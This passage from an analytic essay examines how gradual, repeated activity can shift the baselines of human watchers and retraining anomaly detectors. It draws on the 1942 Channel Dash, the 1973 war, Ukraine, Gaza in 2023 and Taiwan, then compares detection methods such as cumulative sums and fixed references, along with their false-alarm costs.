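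*Perception*, a text on intelligence analysis, describes an experiment that fits the hypothesis. Subjects look through a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. Those who start with the man still see a man in later drawings where someone shown only one of them would see a woman. The same happens in reverse to those who start with the woman.

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) applied such research to intelligence work. Analysts usually start watching a problem when the evidence is poorest, then receive the rest in small pieces, none of which may be enough to change their minds. Heuer thought this could put them at a disadvantage compared with a policymaker who arrives late and sees better evidence from the start. But he warned that it is hard to show that any particular historical mistake came mainly from one of these mental habits, and that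 caution applies to every case below.

As with a shifted baseline, nobody raises an alarm, but the error is nearly the opposite. The baseline in the depot's model rises with the traffic, while the person looking at the drawings keeps the old description after the figure has changed. Heuer gives an extreme example of this persistence from the Second World War, when British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, in order to make its other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing in the agent's loyalty however blatantly he behaved.

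The remedies also differ. Although a newcomer who looks only at the current drawing can correct the first viewer's mistake, a new model trained only on the depot's latest month would repeat the old model's error.

People can also get used to a level of something, as those who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. This habituation is closer to what the software does, and Germany tried to exploit it in British radar operators in 1942.

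### The Channel Dash

At the start of 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* were at Brest, on the French Atlantic coast, where British aircraft kept bombing them. On 12 January Hitler ordered them home. The short route ran up the English Channel, past British guns, airfields and coastal radar. The Germans decided to leave Brest at night to achieve surprise, and to pass the narrowest part of the Channel in daylight under heavy fighter cover.

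The Germans needed to jam the British coastal radar, but a sudden increase in jamming would itself have warned the British. According to Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study of the Royal Air Force's part in the affair, General Wolfgang Martini of the Luftwaffe solved this by making the jamming gradually longer and stronger over two weeks so that the operators would get used to it. On the day, heavy jamming from coastal stations and two specially equipped Heinkel aircraft hid the ships' radar echoes.

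Martini's problem was much the same as the depot group's, and so was his solution.

The ships left on the evening of 11 February and reached Germany by the morning of the 13th. The British ordered their planned response about fourteen hours after the ships left, and the aircraft, torpedo boats, destroyers and coastal guns that then attacked did no serious damage. Mines laid by British bombers damaged both battlecruisers on the last part of the voyage.

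### Did the jamming really grow?

Accounts disagree about whether the jamming increased gradually. *Deception Maxims* quotes one in which it lasted slightly longer each day. The US Army manual uses the episode to illustrate how people miss small changes, but says the Germans jammed the radar "every day at the same time" until the operators blamed the atmosphere, which would not illustrate the point if the jamming never changed. In the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR*, the noise increases gradually over three days. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) dates the first low-power jamming to early February and says the Germans slowly raised its intensity to disguise its source.

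The evidence better supports a gradual increase in jamming. Only the manual's account omits it, and Byford's two weeks roughly match the RAF's date of early February. The accounts may share sources, though. Byford relies here on a 1975 book by Peter Kemp, and neither Byford nor the RAF gives the strength or length of the jamming on any particular day. The manual could also be partly right, since the jamming could have started at the same hour every day and run a little longer each time.

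The operators may not have got used to the jamming. Some watch officers reported that the noise was higher than usual, and Byford says they were branded "scaremongers". On the morning of 12 February, jamming began at 9.20, and word of it reached Fighter Command's headquarters about an hour later. People who could still report when the jamming started had not fully accepted it as background. At least part of the failure was in how their superiors handled the reports.

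### How much the jamming mattered

The ships were beyond the range of coastal radar for most of the voyage. Byford writes that they left at 21.15 and that British pilots spotted them at 10.42 the next morning, nearly thirteen and a half hours later. According to the RAF account, they entered radar coverage at about 8.00. Jamming can therefore explain at most the last 2 hours and 42 minutes, about a fifth of the time they went unseen.

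Bad luck and bad management explain much of the rest. Three patrol lines of radar-carrying aircraft lay across the route. On the first line, a German night fighter damaged the aircraft on patrol, its replacement had a blown fuse in the radar, and the next one wouldn't start because of a damp sparking plug. The radar failed on the second line's aircraft, and nobody sent another. A station commander called the third line's aircraft home early because he was worried about fog.

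Coastal Command did not tell the other commands that gaps in its patrols had left the ships unwatched for part of the night. Having received no reports of movement, the other commands assumed that the ships were still in harbour and returned their forces to normal readiness.

On 3 February the Admiralty correctly predicted that the ships would soon try to escape up the Channel, but it firmly expected them to do so in the dark. The jamming had not created this expectation. Secrecy caused further delay, because few officers knew what the code name for the British plan meant, and the pilots who found the ships kept radio silence until they had landed.

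Gradual jamming could not hide all of the German preparations. At least sixteen fighters had to stay over the ships, and British radar picked up the fighters even while the jamming masked the ships. German pilots had flown 450 sorties between 22 January and 10 February, which Byford describes as practice. These flights may also have made the British more used to seeing German aircraft over the Channel, but the unusual amount of flying was still the first real sign that something was happening.

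A newer type of radar near Dover also tracked the ships clearly despite the jamming. Its operators reported something moving north-east at 25 knots, which others at first took for air-sea rescue aircraft. When Squadron Leader Bill Igoe came on duty at Biggin Hill, he realised that 25 knots was too fast for a merchant convoy and far too slow for an aircraft, but about right for the warships. He warned his headquarters and sent two Spitfires to look. According to the RAF account, his warning did not get the priority it deserved.

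Igoe judged the plot by what he knew of ships and aircraft. Two weeks of jamming could not change how fast a merchant ship sails, but it could change what the operators took for ordinary noise.

The jamming also differed from the depot's extra traffic in that it was meant to conceal something else. The computer experiment closer to jamming is Rubinstein and colleagues', in which the attacker added junk traffic so that a later flood would look like ordinary variation. Jamming also works on a fully alert operator, because an echo lost in noise is hard to see however suspicious the operator is.

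The Germans swept the route for mines at night and in separate sections, so that no single section would reveal where the ships were going. British codebreakers, who were reading German naval messages, still pieced the route together. The Admiralty passed it on at 12.29 on 12 February, ten minutes after the guns at Dover had opened fire on the ships.

### The raids before Peenemünde

In 1943 the RAF established a routine that it did not have to expand. According to the US Army manual, it regularly sent Mosquito bombers along the same route to Berlin. The flights sent people in cities along the route to shelters and repeatedly triggered German defences over the capital. On the night of 17 August, eight Mosquitoes flew to Berlin again while 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre on the Baltic coast.

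The Germans mistook the Mosquitoes for the start of another attack on Berlin and sent 203 fighters there. The RAF lost one Mosquito and 40 of the main force, and all but 26 of the 597 bombers attacked the target. The manual also repeats a German claim that the defenders might have shot down another 160 if the ruse had failed. That would have brought the losses to about a third of the force, but the figure is a guess.

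The manual groups this with the Channel Dash as an example of conditioning, but the Germans had not become less responsive, since they sent 203 aircraft against eight. They had learned from repeated flights what a few Mosquitoes on that route meant, and this led them to misread the flight on 17 August.

The diversion fitted an existing pattern, so the baseline did not need to shift, which makes it closer to evasion than to baseline shifting. The main force did not match any routine and depended on the fighters being elsewhere.

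### Egypt's exercises and Israel's assumptions

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Egypt had spent months making its preparations look routine. By the usual count, it had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year, and it presented the final build-up as an autumn exercise. That spring, Israel had partly mobilised in response to an apparent threat, at a cost of millions of dollars, but no attack had come.

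A history of false alarms makes the next alarm harder to act on. An officer who wants to mobilise has to explain why this exercise is different from the others, and risks mobilising needlessly again. Israeli officers faced a similar difficulty in October 2023, when Hamas activated SIM cards, which it had done before without attacking. The quiet summer of 1973 also raised the standing of Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, who had thought in the spring that war was unlikely.

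But Israeli intelligence had another reason to discount the build-up, a theory later known as "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was older than the 1973 exercises, and an analyst who believed it would have had grounds to dismiss an Egyptian build-up even if there had been no earlier ones.

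The last days before the war help to separate the two explanations. The Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, a revealing act of the kind that deception planners try to leave until the last moment. Months of exercises could not have accustomed analysts to this. If Israeli analysts had merely grown tired of exercises, the evacuation should have changed their judgement. It worried some of them, and Israel raised its alert level but did not begin a general mobilisation until the morning of the attack.

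The assumption therefore seems to have done more damage than habituation, although each false alarm made the assumption look more credible. This fits Heuer's conclusion that it is far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it. The US Army manual summarises 131 historical cases. In 110 of them (84%), planners built their deception around the enemy's existing beliefs, and surprise was more likely when they did.

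In 1973, the closest thing to a moving baseline was the way US intelligence analysts compared daily reports. Heuer describes a classified review of US intelligence agencies' performance before that year's Arab-Israeli war. By their own accounts, analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's. They did not systematically review the accumulated evidence as a whole.

In effect, the analysts' training window was one day long. If a force near a border grew by 5% a day, it would double in about two weeks, but an analyst who compared each day only with the day before would never see a rise of more than 5%. Comparing the force with its size two weeks earlier would reveal the doubling. The review describes how the analysts worked, but it is not evidence that Egypt paced its build-up to exploit their method. A build-up might grow in small steps simply because moving an army takes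 time, so the analysts could have missed it even if their opponent knew nothing about their habits.

### False alerts and surprise

*Deception Maxims* also tried to measure whether false alerts help an attacker, using a database of 232 military engagements from 1914 to 1973 compiled by Barton Whaley, a historian of deception. Readers often get the results from the US Army manual, which garbles them.

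According to the manual, attackers achieved surprise 92% of the time when they combined false alerts with other deception, and 67% of the time when they used deception without false alerts. The manual also says that attackers achieved surprise in all 23 cases that had both false alerts and deception. The same combination can't have succeeded in both 92% and 100% of cases, but the figures would be consistent if 92% covers all cases with false alerts, whether or not the attacker also used deception, and 67% covers all cases without false alerts.

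If so, the gap of 25 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of false alerts. The group without them would include attackers who used no deception, and some of those attacks may have failed to achieve surprise for that reason. Every attack that used false alerts but failed to achieve surprise would have lacked other deception. False alerts may therefore have worked mainly as part of a larger plan.

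The 23 successes out of 23 are also less conclusive than they look, because a random sample of 23 would contain no failures about one time in twenty even if the true success rate were 88%. The manual warns elsewhere against drawing conclusions from small samples.

A database built from written history could easily contain too many successful deceptions. Heuer points out that historians are drawn to these cases and people remember them, while operations without deception get much less notice.

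A more serious limitation for a defender is that the database includes only engagements. Suppose 100 armies hold repeated exercises near a border and two of them eventually attack, both by surprise. A list of engagements would include only those two, so false alerts would appear to lead to surprise every time. But a defender who assumed the exercises were harmless would have been right about 98 of the 100 armies. A defender can use Whaley's cases to estimate how often attacks that followed false alerts came as a surprise, but not how likely an attack is after a series of false alerts.

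An army that keeps delaying an attack for lack of fuel or good weather might unintentionally condition its enemy to dismiss warnings. Germany repeatedly postponed its 1940 offensive in western Europe, and each postponement could make an accurate warning look false.

### If a retrained detector had been watching

Replacing the human watchers with a detector that keeps retraining shows which of these cases resemble the depot.

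In the Channel Dash, such a detector might have compared each day's radar noise with the average of the previous few days. If the noise rose as smoothly as Byford describes, the detector could have accepted the whole two-week increase, whereas one with a fixed baseline from January would probably have raised an alarm before the ships sailed. The Channel Dash is therefore the only one of the three deceptions with a plausible drifting baseline. The example would not fit if the jamming on 12 February was much heavier than the day before, because even a detector with an updating baseline would then have detected the jump.

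Once the Mosquito flights had become regular, they would not have moved a baseline. A detector trained on a month of them would have treated eight more as normal, whether or not it kept learning after that month.

For Egypt's mobilisations, the outcome would depend on whether the agency retrained its detector on flagged data. The first call-up would have raised an alarm because it would have been a large and sudden departure from normal. If the agency then left flagged periods out of retraining, the detector would have kept raising alarms at each call-up. People who had seen earlier call-ups come to nothing would then have had to decide how to respond, so the deception would have relied on conditioning them rather than the detector.

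If the agency kept those periods in the training data, about twenty call-ups in a year could have led the model to classify mobilisation as normal. Repetition would then have poisoned the baseline without the small steps that define a frog-boiling attack. The log would show alarms at the beginning and fewer later.

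## Warning and surprise since 2021: Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan

In 1973, nobody watched the Suez Canal with software that relearned what was normal. Intelligence agencies now use far more automation, so a shifted baseline is at least possible. In each of three recent cases, Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan, the questions are whether the activity grew gradually, whether the people watching came to treat it as normal, and whether there is evidence that a retrained model played a part.

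### Russia's two build-ups

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved more than 100,000 troops towards Ukraine, by the European Union's estimate, and called the movement an exercise. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered them back to their bases, though some heavy equipment stayed behind. Troops began to gather again that autumn, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

As in 1973, a threat that came to nothing was followed months later by a real attack, but this time the United States and Britain warned of it well in advance. On 3 December 2021 The Washington Post reported a US intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. The Americans thought only about 70,000 were in place by then, fewer than in the spring, although the two counts may not have covered the same areas. A detector trained on the spring build-up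 would probably have classified the December force as normal.

The warning therefore can't have come from counting troops alone. The Washington Post later reported that US agencies had used satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources to learn about Russia's planning, and that officials had briefed President Biden on it in October. Such evidence of a plan is still valuable even if an earlier build-up ended peacefully.

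Later signs supported the warning. In January US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which would be more useful in a war than in an exercise. The force also grew too fast to look like slow drift. The American ambassador to the OSCE, a European security organisation, put it at about 100,000 on 30 January and between 169,000 and 190,000 on 18 February. Even by the lower figure, it had grown by more than two-thirds in under three weeks.

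Other governments could see the same troops but reached different conclusions. France's most senior officer, Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. This was a mistaken assumption about motives, like Israel's "concept" in 1973, rather than fatigue with exercises. Ukraine's position is harder to interpret. When President Zelensky complained in January that talk of war was causing panic, Ukraine may have become used to the hostile Russian forces beside it since 2014, but its government also had economic reasons to sound calm.

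The well-known public accounts don't attribute either the warning or the doubts to a pattern-of-life model. The nearest thing to an automated alarm came from Google Maps. At about 3.15 on the morning of the invasion, Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California and his colleagues noticed a traffic jam on a road near the Russian city of Belgorod. Google's software had registered slow-moving phones, probably of civilians held up by the army. Lewis's team understood the jam because they had already seen a radar image of Russian armour nearby, but when they noticed it the invasion was only hours away.

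If Putin had changed his mind in February 2022, the American warning that he would invade Ukraine would have looked like one more false alarm. Israeli officials may have misread earlier activity in Gaza in the same way.

### The night of 6 October 2023

At 9 p.m. on 6 October 2023, Hamas activated dozens of SIM cards in Gaza, some of them Israeli. According to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, Israeli officials believe Hamas had used a string of emojis to tell the Nukhba, the elite force that led the next day's attack, to equip itself with the cards. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed the activity and told Military Intelligence by WhatsApp. Officials discussed it until 11.30 and noted that such activations happened every few weeks.

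More signs followed, and officials found a separate explanation for each. They attributed movements within Hamas to fear of an Israeli assassination, because details of a cabinet meeting had leaked. They put the next signs down to routine checks. Then they saw something irregular among Hamas's rocket units. According to details that the military censor had only just released, published in *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026), Israeli intelligence had also detected Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, entering an underground emergency shelter, and had noticed changes in the positions of anti-tank units.

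Israel Hayom (2025) published details of the Shin Bet's own inquiry. At about 1 a.m. the agency's southern region circulated a summary that described "a sequence of concerning signs" of an attack but also indications of "routine and restraint". At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that the unusual activity "may point to an offensive action", but it could not say how large the action might be or when it would come.

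The response was small. The army requested two drones, increased the readiness of its rocket defences and recalled some commanders, but left battalion commanders on leave. The Shin Bet sent a special team south in case of a raid or kidnapping. Senior intelligence officers agreed that the evidence did not justify even the lowest level of alert. The attack began at about 6.30. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that around 5,000 people crossed the border, whereas Southern Command's worst case had been about 70 attackers in two places.

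### How many SIM cards, and compared with what?

The censor released the SIM card story in February 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army and the Shin Bet denied a claim that Hamas had activated 1,000 Israeli cards at once. Both said the number was in the dozens. The newspaper could not establish whether it was dozens or hundreds, and heard hints of more than one round of activations. Later accounts, including Ilnai's *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (2024) and a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), also differ about the timing and how unusual the activation was.

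| Account | Number | Timing | Comparison with earlier activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Shin Bet statement, in The Jerusalem Post | Dozens | Before the attack | Cards already used in previous incidents |
| Ilnai | Dozens | All at once, on the evening of 6 October | "Far larger number", across a wider area |
| Shin Bet inquiry, in Israel Hayom | About 45 | By 5 October | 38 in the 2022 holidays, 37 in Ramadan 2023 |
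| Michigan Public | 45 | Gradually, from the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack | A similar number a year earlier |
| Ynetnews | Dozens | 9 p.m. on 6 October | Similar activity every few weeks |

The Shin Bet's figures do not support "far larger". The earlier activations averaged 37.5 devices, and 45 is exactly 20% more. If a detector allowed the same 20% as the one at the invented depot, 45 devices would fall exactly on its alarm threshold. Ilnai could still be correct if Hamas activated many more cards later in the night, or if the cards were unusually widely spread. A simple count would miss the spread because it discards location.

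Even in the slowest account, Hamas switched on the SIM cards over about a day and a half, too short a time to shift a baseline unless the model retrains almost continuously. The previous year's activations had more influence, because officials judged the new one against them.

### Cancelled attacks in the baseline

That standard was probably wrong. The Shin Bet learned afterwards that Hamas had considered attacking during the 2022 holidays and Ramadan 2023. According to Zitun's account of the army's investigations, Hamas first planned the invasion for the Jewish High Holidays in 2022 and then for Passover in 2023, which fell during Ramadan.

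The activations that officials remembered as harmless may therefore have been preparations for attacks that Hamas called off. Officials saw a real similarity, but it should have worried them. An agency that labels every period without an attack as harmless would make the same error when retraining a model, and the model would learn to treat preparations for an attack as normal.

Nothing suggests that Hamas did this on purpose with the SIM cards. Ilnai writes that Hamas did not know Israel regarded these activations as a warning sign. The army's investigators concluded that Hamas postponed its plans so that it could improve the readiness of its forces. Some press reports say instead that it abandoned the Passover plan after noticing changes in Israeli deployments. If those reports are right, Israel's precaution worked, but Israel remembered the episode as a false alarm.

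Hamas seems to have used the border protests deliberately. According to Ilnai, the Gaza Division realised only in hindsight that they were part of a deception. Hamas used them to observe how Israeli troops responded and to attach explosives to the fence, and the army lowered its alert level whenever the protests ended. Violent protests had taken place on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was quiet. "The border was so quiet that I had nothing to write," a duty intelligence officer told investigators, as reported in Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

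### Convoys and drills in plain view

The clearest example of gradual growth in Gaza involved pickup trucks. A source familiar with Southern Command told Ilnai that Hamas began by driving one truck along the fence, then ten, and eventually 30 every morning, until "everyone became accustomed to it". A former lookout described armed men in about 30 trucks passing three times a day, roughly 300 metres from the fence. Intelligence officials at Southern Command said they had taken the lookouts' reports seriously but had seen no change in Hamas's routine, which by then included the convoys.

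This is much like the depot, except that people were doing the learning. The story comes from one unnamed source speaking after the attack, and it includes no dates. If the convoy went from one truck to ten in a single step, almost any detector would have raised an alarm. The growth might have been more gradual than the source's summary suggests, but the published account doesn't show whether it was.

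Hamas's training was also visible, and some analysts understood its purpose. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, argued that Hamas was rehearsing a real invasion plan, which Israel called "Jericho Wall". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed this scenario as "imaginary" and the exercises as "showmanship". Three weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 wrote a detailed report on drills in which Hamas practised seizing outposts and taking hostages.

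Knowing how the deception might work did not help much. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if Israel fell for an attack disguised as a drill or mistook Hamas's heightened readiness for fear of an Israeli strike. By October 2023 he was in charge of Southern Command, and he made both mistakes in a phone call at 3 a.m. on the 7th, according to reporting that Zitun cites.

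Habituation and prior belief are hard to separate here. The army's investigators found that officials explained away the night's signs mainly by pointing to similar past incidents. Those explanations were also easy to accept because most senior officials already believed Hamas was deterred. That belief can't explain everything, since the Gaza Division had gone on high alert earlier in 2023 over a suspected attack that never came. That alert may have made commanders more reluctant to call another, although Ilnai's sources do not say so.

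The army and the Shin Bet conducted these inquiries into their own failures. A panel of military experts that reviewed the army's work concluded in November 2025 that the intelligence collected that night could have produced a clear warning, as i24NEWS reported. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

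### What is known about the software in Gaza

Southern Command had an "indicators and warnings model", a set of anomalies that together would suggest a Nukhba raid. Ilnai reports that the most important sign was the disappearance of fighters' phone signals, because the Israelis expected the fighters to approach the border through tunnels. That night the phones were still in range. Most fighters kept to their usual routine because they did not learn of the attack until about 4 a.m., and they then crossed above ground.

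From this description, the model sounds more like a checklist than software that retrains itself. It failed because its designers had prepared for a different kind of attack, and the sign they expected never appeared. A fixed standard can therefore fail without anyone needing to shift a baseline.

Other accounts cast some doubt on this one. Zitun writes that the signs that night included militants disappearing into tunnels. The army's investigators found that Unit 8200 had no active surveillance of lower-ranking Hamas operatives, so it is unclear whose phones Ilnai's sources meant. The Shin Bet may have been tracking some phones that Unit 8200 was not.

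Signals from the Shin Bet's own technological tool prompted the 3.03 warning. The agency has not published how the tool works or whether it retrains, but the tool did detect something unusual, which it would not have done if its baseline had been successfully shifted. The public evidence therefore suggests that people discounted warnings, not that a model had come to treat unusual activity as normal.

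Software may have contributed in another way, separate from the problem of a moving baseline. Roni Numa, the general leading the army's inquiry into its handling of Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Numa as "very shocked" by this. A transcript can preserve the words but lose meaning that a specialist would have heard.

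### Larger exercises around Taiwan

China has not attacked Taiwan, so there is no hidden preparation to study in hindsight. The concern is that China's exercises have become so large and frequent that a real attack could begin under cover of one.

In February 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that the United States was "very close" to a point where "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning", according to the Taipei Times. Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* reports him saying that China's summer exercise had involved one brigade in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024. The 2024 exercise also included 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft.

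The number of brigades grew in large steps, sixfold in one year and then sevenfold in two years, so a detector that compared each summer with the last one on record would have raised an alarm both times. Detection is harder afterwards, because once 42 brigades have assembled and gone home, the next 42 resemble an exercise. An invasion force of that size would fit the existing baseline, which would make it a case of evasion.

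Paparo used the same speech to call for more weapons and faster procurement, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but that doesn't make the figures wrong.

China held its most recent named exercise, Justice Mission, from 29 to 31 December 2025. Taiwan counted 89 aircraft and 28 ships on the first day, according to *Creeping Closer* by Reed, Connell and Walberg. On the second day, 27 rockets landed in the sea north and south of the island. Taiwanese media reported that ten of them fell within 24 nautical miles of the coast, closer than in any previous live-fire exercise.

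Chinese state media presented Justice Mission as a snap exercise, but Taiwan's defence ministry said its intelligence agencies had noticed irregular activity and possible preparations several days earlier. The ministry has an interest in claiming that it had warning. If its account is right, daily Chinese activity had not yet hidden the preparations for a large exercise.

### A quiet November by one measure

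The number of Chinese military flights around Taiwan fluctuated in 2026. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, gives monthly totals of between 173 and 294. November had the highest total of the year, and 2 November the highest daily count, with 49 aircraft. November's 294 flights were 27% above October's 232 but 27% below the 402 of November 2025. A model with a one-month training window might therefore have raised an alarm, while one that compared each month with the same month a year earlier would have registered a decline.

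Neither comparison would have revealed the activity further out at sea. A senior Taiwanese security official said China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region early that month, in a deployment larger than Justice Mission. The official called the deployment "silent intimidation", according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). China announced no exercise and said its aircraft carrier was on routine training.

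Chinese state media have been fairly open about making such activity normal. Global Times' *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026) describes a move from periodic operations to "an around-the-clock, regularized presence". The editorial argues that years of named and announced exercises had accustomed Taiwan's government to a "familiar playbook" for managing public opinion. It presents the constant presence as a deterrent to Taiwanese independence and does not mention concealing an attack.

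### Training, signalling and pressure

There are simpler explanations for the exercises than an attempt to dull Taiwan's warning system. A larger navy needs larger exercises, especially if China wants fleets from different regions to operate together. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China usually holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer.

Exercises also send political messages. Chinese officials linked Justice Mission to an $11.1 billion US arms package for Taiwan, and Chinese agencies published posters of missiles hitting the island. Reed and colleagues expect future operations to focus on eroding confidence and complicating decisions "rather than preparing for immediate invasion". Unlike a baseline shift, which works best unnoticed, this kind of signalling works only if people notice it.

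The November deployment fits less well, because China neither announced it nor hid it. The Taiwanese official compared it to a robber who lets a bank teller see a concealed gun without setting off the alarm. The comparison implies that China wanted Taiwan to notice the threat without triggering an international response.

These motives don't rule out conditioning as a side effect, since watchers could get used to exercises that China holds only for training. So far, though, Taiwanese officials do not appear to have relaxed. In October 2026 the defence ministry said it was watching closely for large drills as the usual peak season approached, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026).

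Officials also believe that sustained Chinese operations leave Taiwan's military less time to respond to a crisis, Chung (2026) reports in *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*. This problem would remain even if analysts never got used to the operations, because ships that are already nearby have less distance to cover.

None of these accounts of Taiwan describes a deployed model that retrains on Chinese activity. Paparo suggested using AI to detect early signs of an attack, but the published remarks do not cover what data it would learn from.

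## How a slow shift can be detected, and at what price

An agency that relies on a retrained model can still detect a slow shift by also comparing current behaviour with a reference the watched group has not changed, such as an old baseline or the behaviour of similar groups. But harmless people also change their behaviour, and most comparisons that reveal a slow attack will flag them too.

### Adding up small departures

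In the earlier moving-average example, behaviour rose by 0.2 standard deviations per period. Its distance from the moving baseline stayed below the threshold of 3, while a fixed reference would have raised an alarm in period 16.

A *cumulative sum* is quicker, because it adds up departures that would each go unnoticed:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *z*(*t*) is how far behaviour in period *t* lies above the reference, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The total *S* can't fall below zero, so a quiet year for the group can't offset a later rise. In this example *k* is 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5.

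Against the fixed reference, the first two periods add nothing to the total, because 0.2 and 0.4 are both below the allowance. The total is 0.1 after period 3, 0.9 after period 5 and 4.9 after period 9. In period 10 it reaches 6.4 and sets off the alarm, six periods before the plain threshold would.

The sum still detects this rise in period 12 when measured against the moving baseline. But if behaviour rises by only 0.04 per period, the gap from the moving baseline levels off at 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. This is less than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero however long the rise continues. The sum does raise an alarm for this slower rise, in period 28, when measured against the fixed reference.

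| Detector | Rise of 0.2 per period | Rise of 0.04 per period | Harmless one-off rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3, moving baseline | Never | Never | No alarm |
| Cumulative sum, moving baseline | Period 12 | Never | No alarm |
| Threshold of 3, fixed reference | Period 16 | Period 76 | No alarm |
| Cumulative sum, fixed reference | Period 10 | Period 28 | Period 11 |

On a moving baseline, the plain threshold misses any steady rise of up to 0.3 per period, and the cumulative sum misses any rise of up to *k* × λ, which is 0.05. Adding the cumulative sum therefore forces an attacker to move six times more slowly. By the earlier formula, the same shift would also require six times as much extra activity.

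These figures leave out random variation, which would occasionally push the sum on the moving baseline above 5 even during the slower rise. But each alarm would look like a stray one.

### What honest change costs

Random false alarms are not the main drawback of the cumulative sum. If weeks are independent, a standard approximation gives the sum one false alarm about every 940 weeks, compared with one every 740 for a single-week threshold of 3. An agency following 10,000 groups would get about 11 false alarms a week from the sum and 13 or 14 from the threshold. In practice, busy weeks tend to cluster, which inflates a running total more than it affects a single-week test.

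Legitimate changes cause more trouble with a fixed reference than with a moving baseline. Suppose a depot wins a new customer and its traffic rises permanently by one standard deviation. Against the moving baseline, the cumulative sum peaks at about 1.7 and falls back to zero as the model adapts to the new level. Against the fixed reference, it exceeds 5 in period 11 and keeps growing until someone resets it.

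No choice of *k* or alarm level can separate an attack from innocent growth if both produce the same measurements. A furniture business that grows by 0.04 per period sets off the alarm in period 28, and so does a group preparing an attack that grows at the same rate. If an agency watched 2,000 depots, of which 100 grew that much for innocent reasons and one was hostile, it would have to investigate 101 alarms to find one real case. These proportions are invented, and the mobility and email studies do not provide real ones.

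The agency also has to replace its fixed reference eventually. Each reset is a form of retraining, and a patient group can exploit it in the same way. If the agency reset the reference to the current level every 52 weeks, the group could move almost 3 standard deviations a year without crossing the plain threshold, or about 0.9 without setting off the cumulative sum.

Never updating is worse, at least where the world changes quickly. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares a model that is never retrained with one retrained on a schedule and one retrained only when a monitor detects drift. Drift-triggered retraining was much more accurate than no retraining and only slightly less accurate than scheduled retraining. An agency might therefore be able to retrain less often with little loss of accuracy, leaving fewer updates for people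 to check. But it should not let the drift monitor start retraining unsupervised, because an attacker's slow shift is also drift and would trigger the update the attacker wants.

### Longer memory and several time scales

Lengthening the training window makes the baseline harder to shift gradually. If the moving average gave each new observation a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a rise of 0.04 per period would cross a threshold of 3 in period 138. A rise of less than 0.03 per period would still go undetected. The longer window also prolongs false alarms when someone's life changes suddenly. The new job that moved someone's routine by 6 units would set off alarms for 69 periods, compared with 7 at a weight of 0.1.

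Running both versions gives the agency more information than running either alone. A sudden change, such as a new job, sets off both at once, and the short-memory version then stops raising alarms. A rise of 0.2 per period sets off only the long-memory version, in period 17. If a case sets off only the long-memory version, the change was therefore probably gradual, and analysts could put the case in a separate queue. That queue would still include growing businesses and people who had been out of work for months.

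Kravchik and colleagues found that paired detectors for industrial data were much harder to poison together than separately, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. Kloft and Laskov describe a related method by Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues, in which small models, each trained on a different stretch of past data, screen new data before the main model learns from it. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knew these small models could craft data that would pass all of them. Against a slow shift, the method works only while at least one small model predates the shift.

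### Comparison with similar groups

Comparing a group with similar groups can show whether a change is shared. Suppose a harvest raises traffic at fifty similar depots by 25 units, and a hostile group running one of them adds another 25 there. With a threshold of 20 units, comparing each depot with a fixed reference flags all fifty, while comparing it with the average of the other depots flags only the hostile one.

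This prevents many of the false alarms caused by honest change, but only when the change affects everyone. A depot that wins a customer of its own will still stand out. The comparison also misses a group that drifts towards the average, like the baker who gradually began leaving home at eight, and it is less reliable if several of the supposedly unconnected depots belong to the same group.

An agency could catch drift towards the average by recording how far each group stood from its peers on a given date and later checking whether that gap had changed. The baker used to leave five hours before the rest of the town and now leaves at the same time, so the gap has changed by five hours even though the baker looks ordinary. A harvest would not set off this check, because it shifts everyone's hours together. The check would still flag every baker who genuinely changed jobs.

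### Returning to an earlier model

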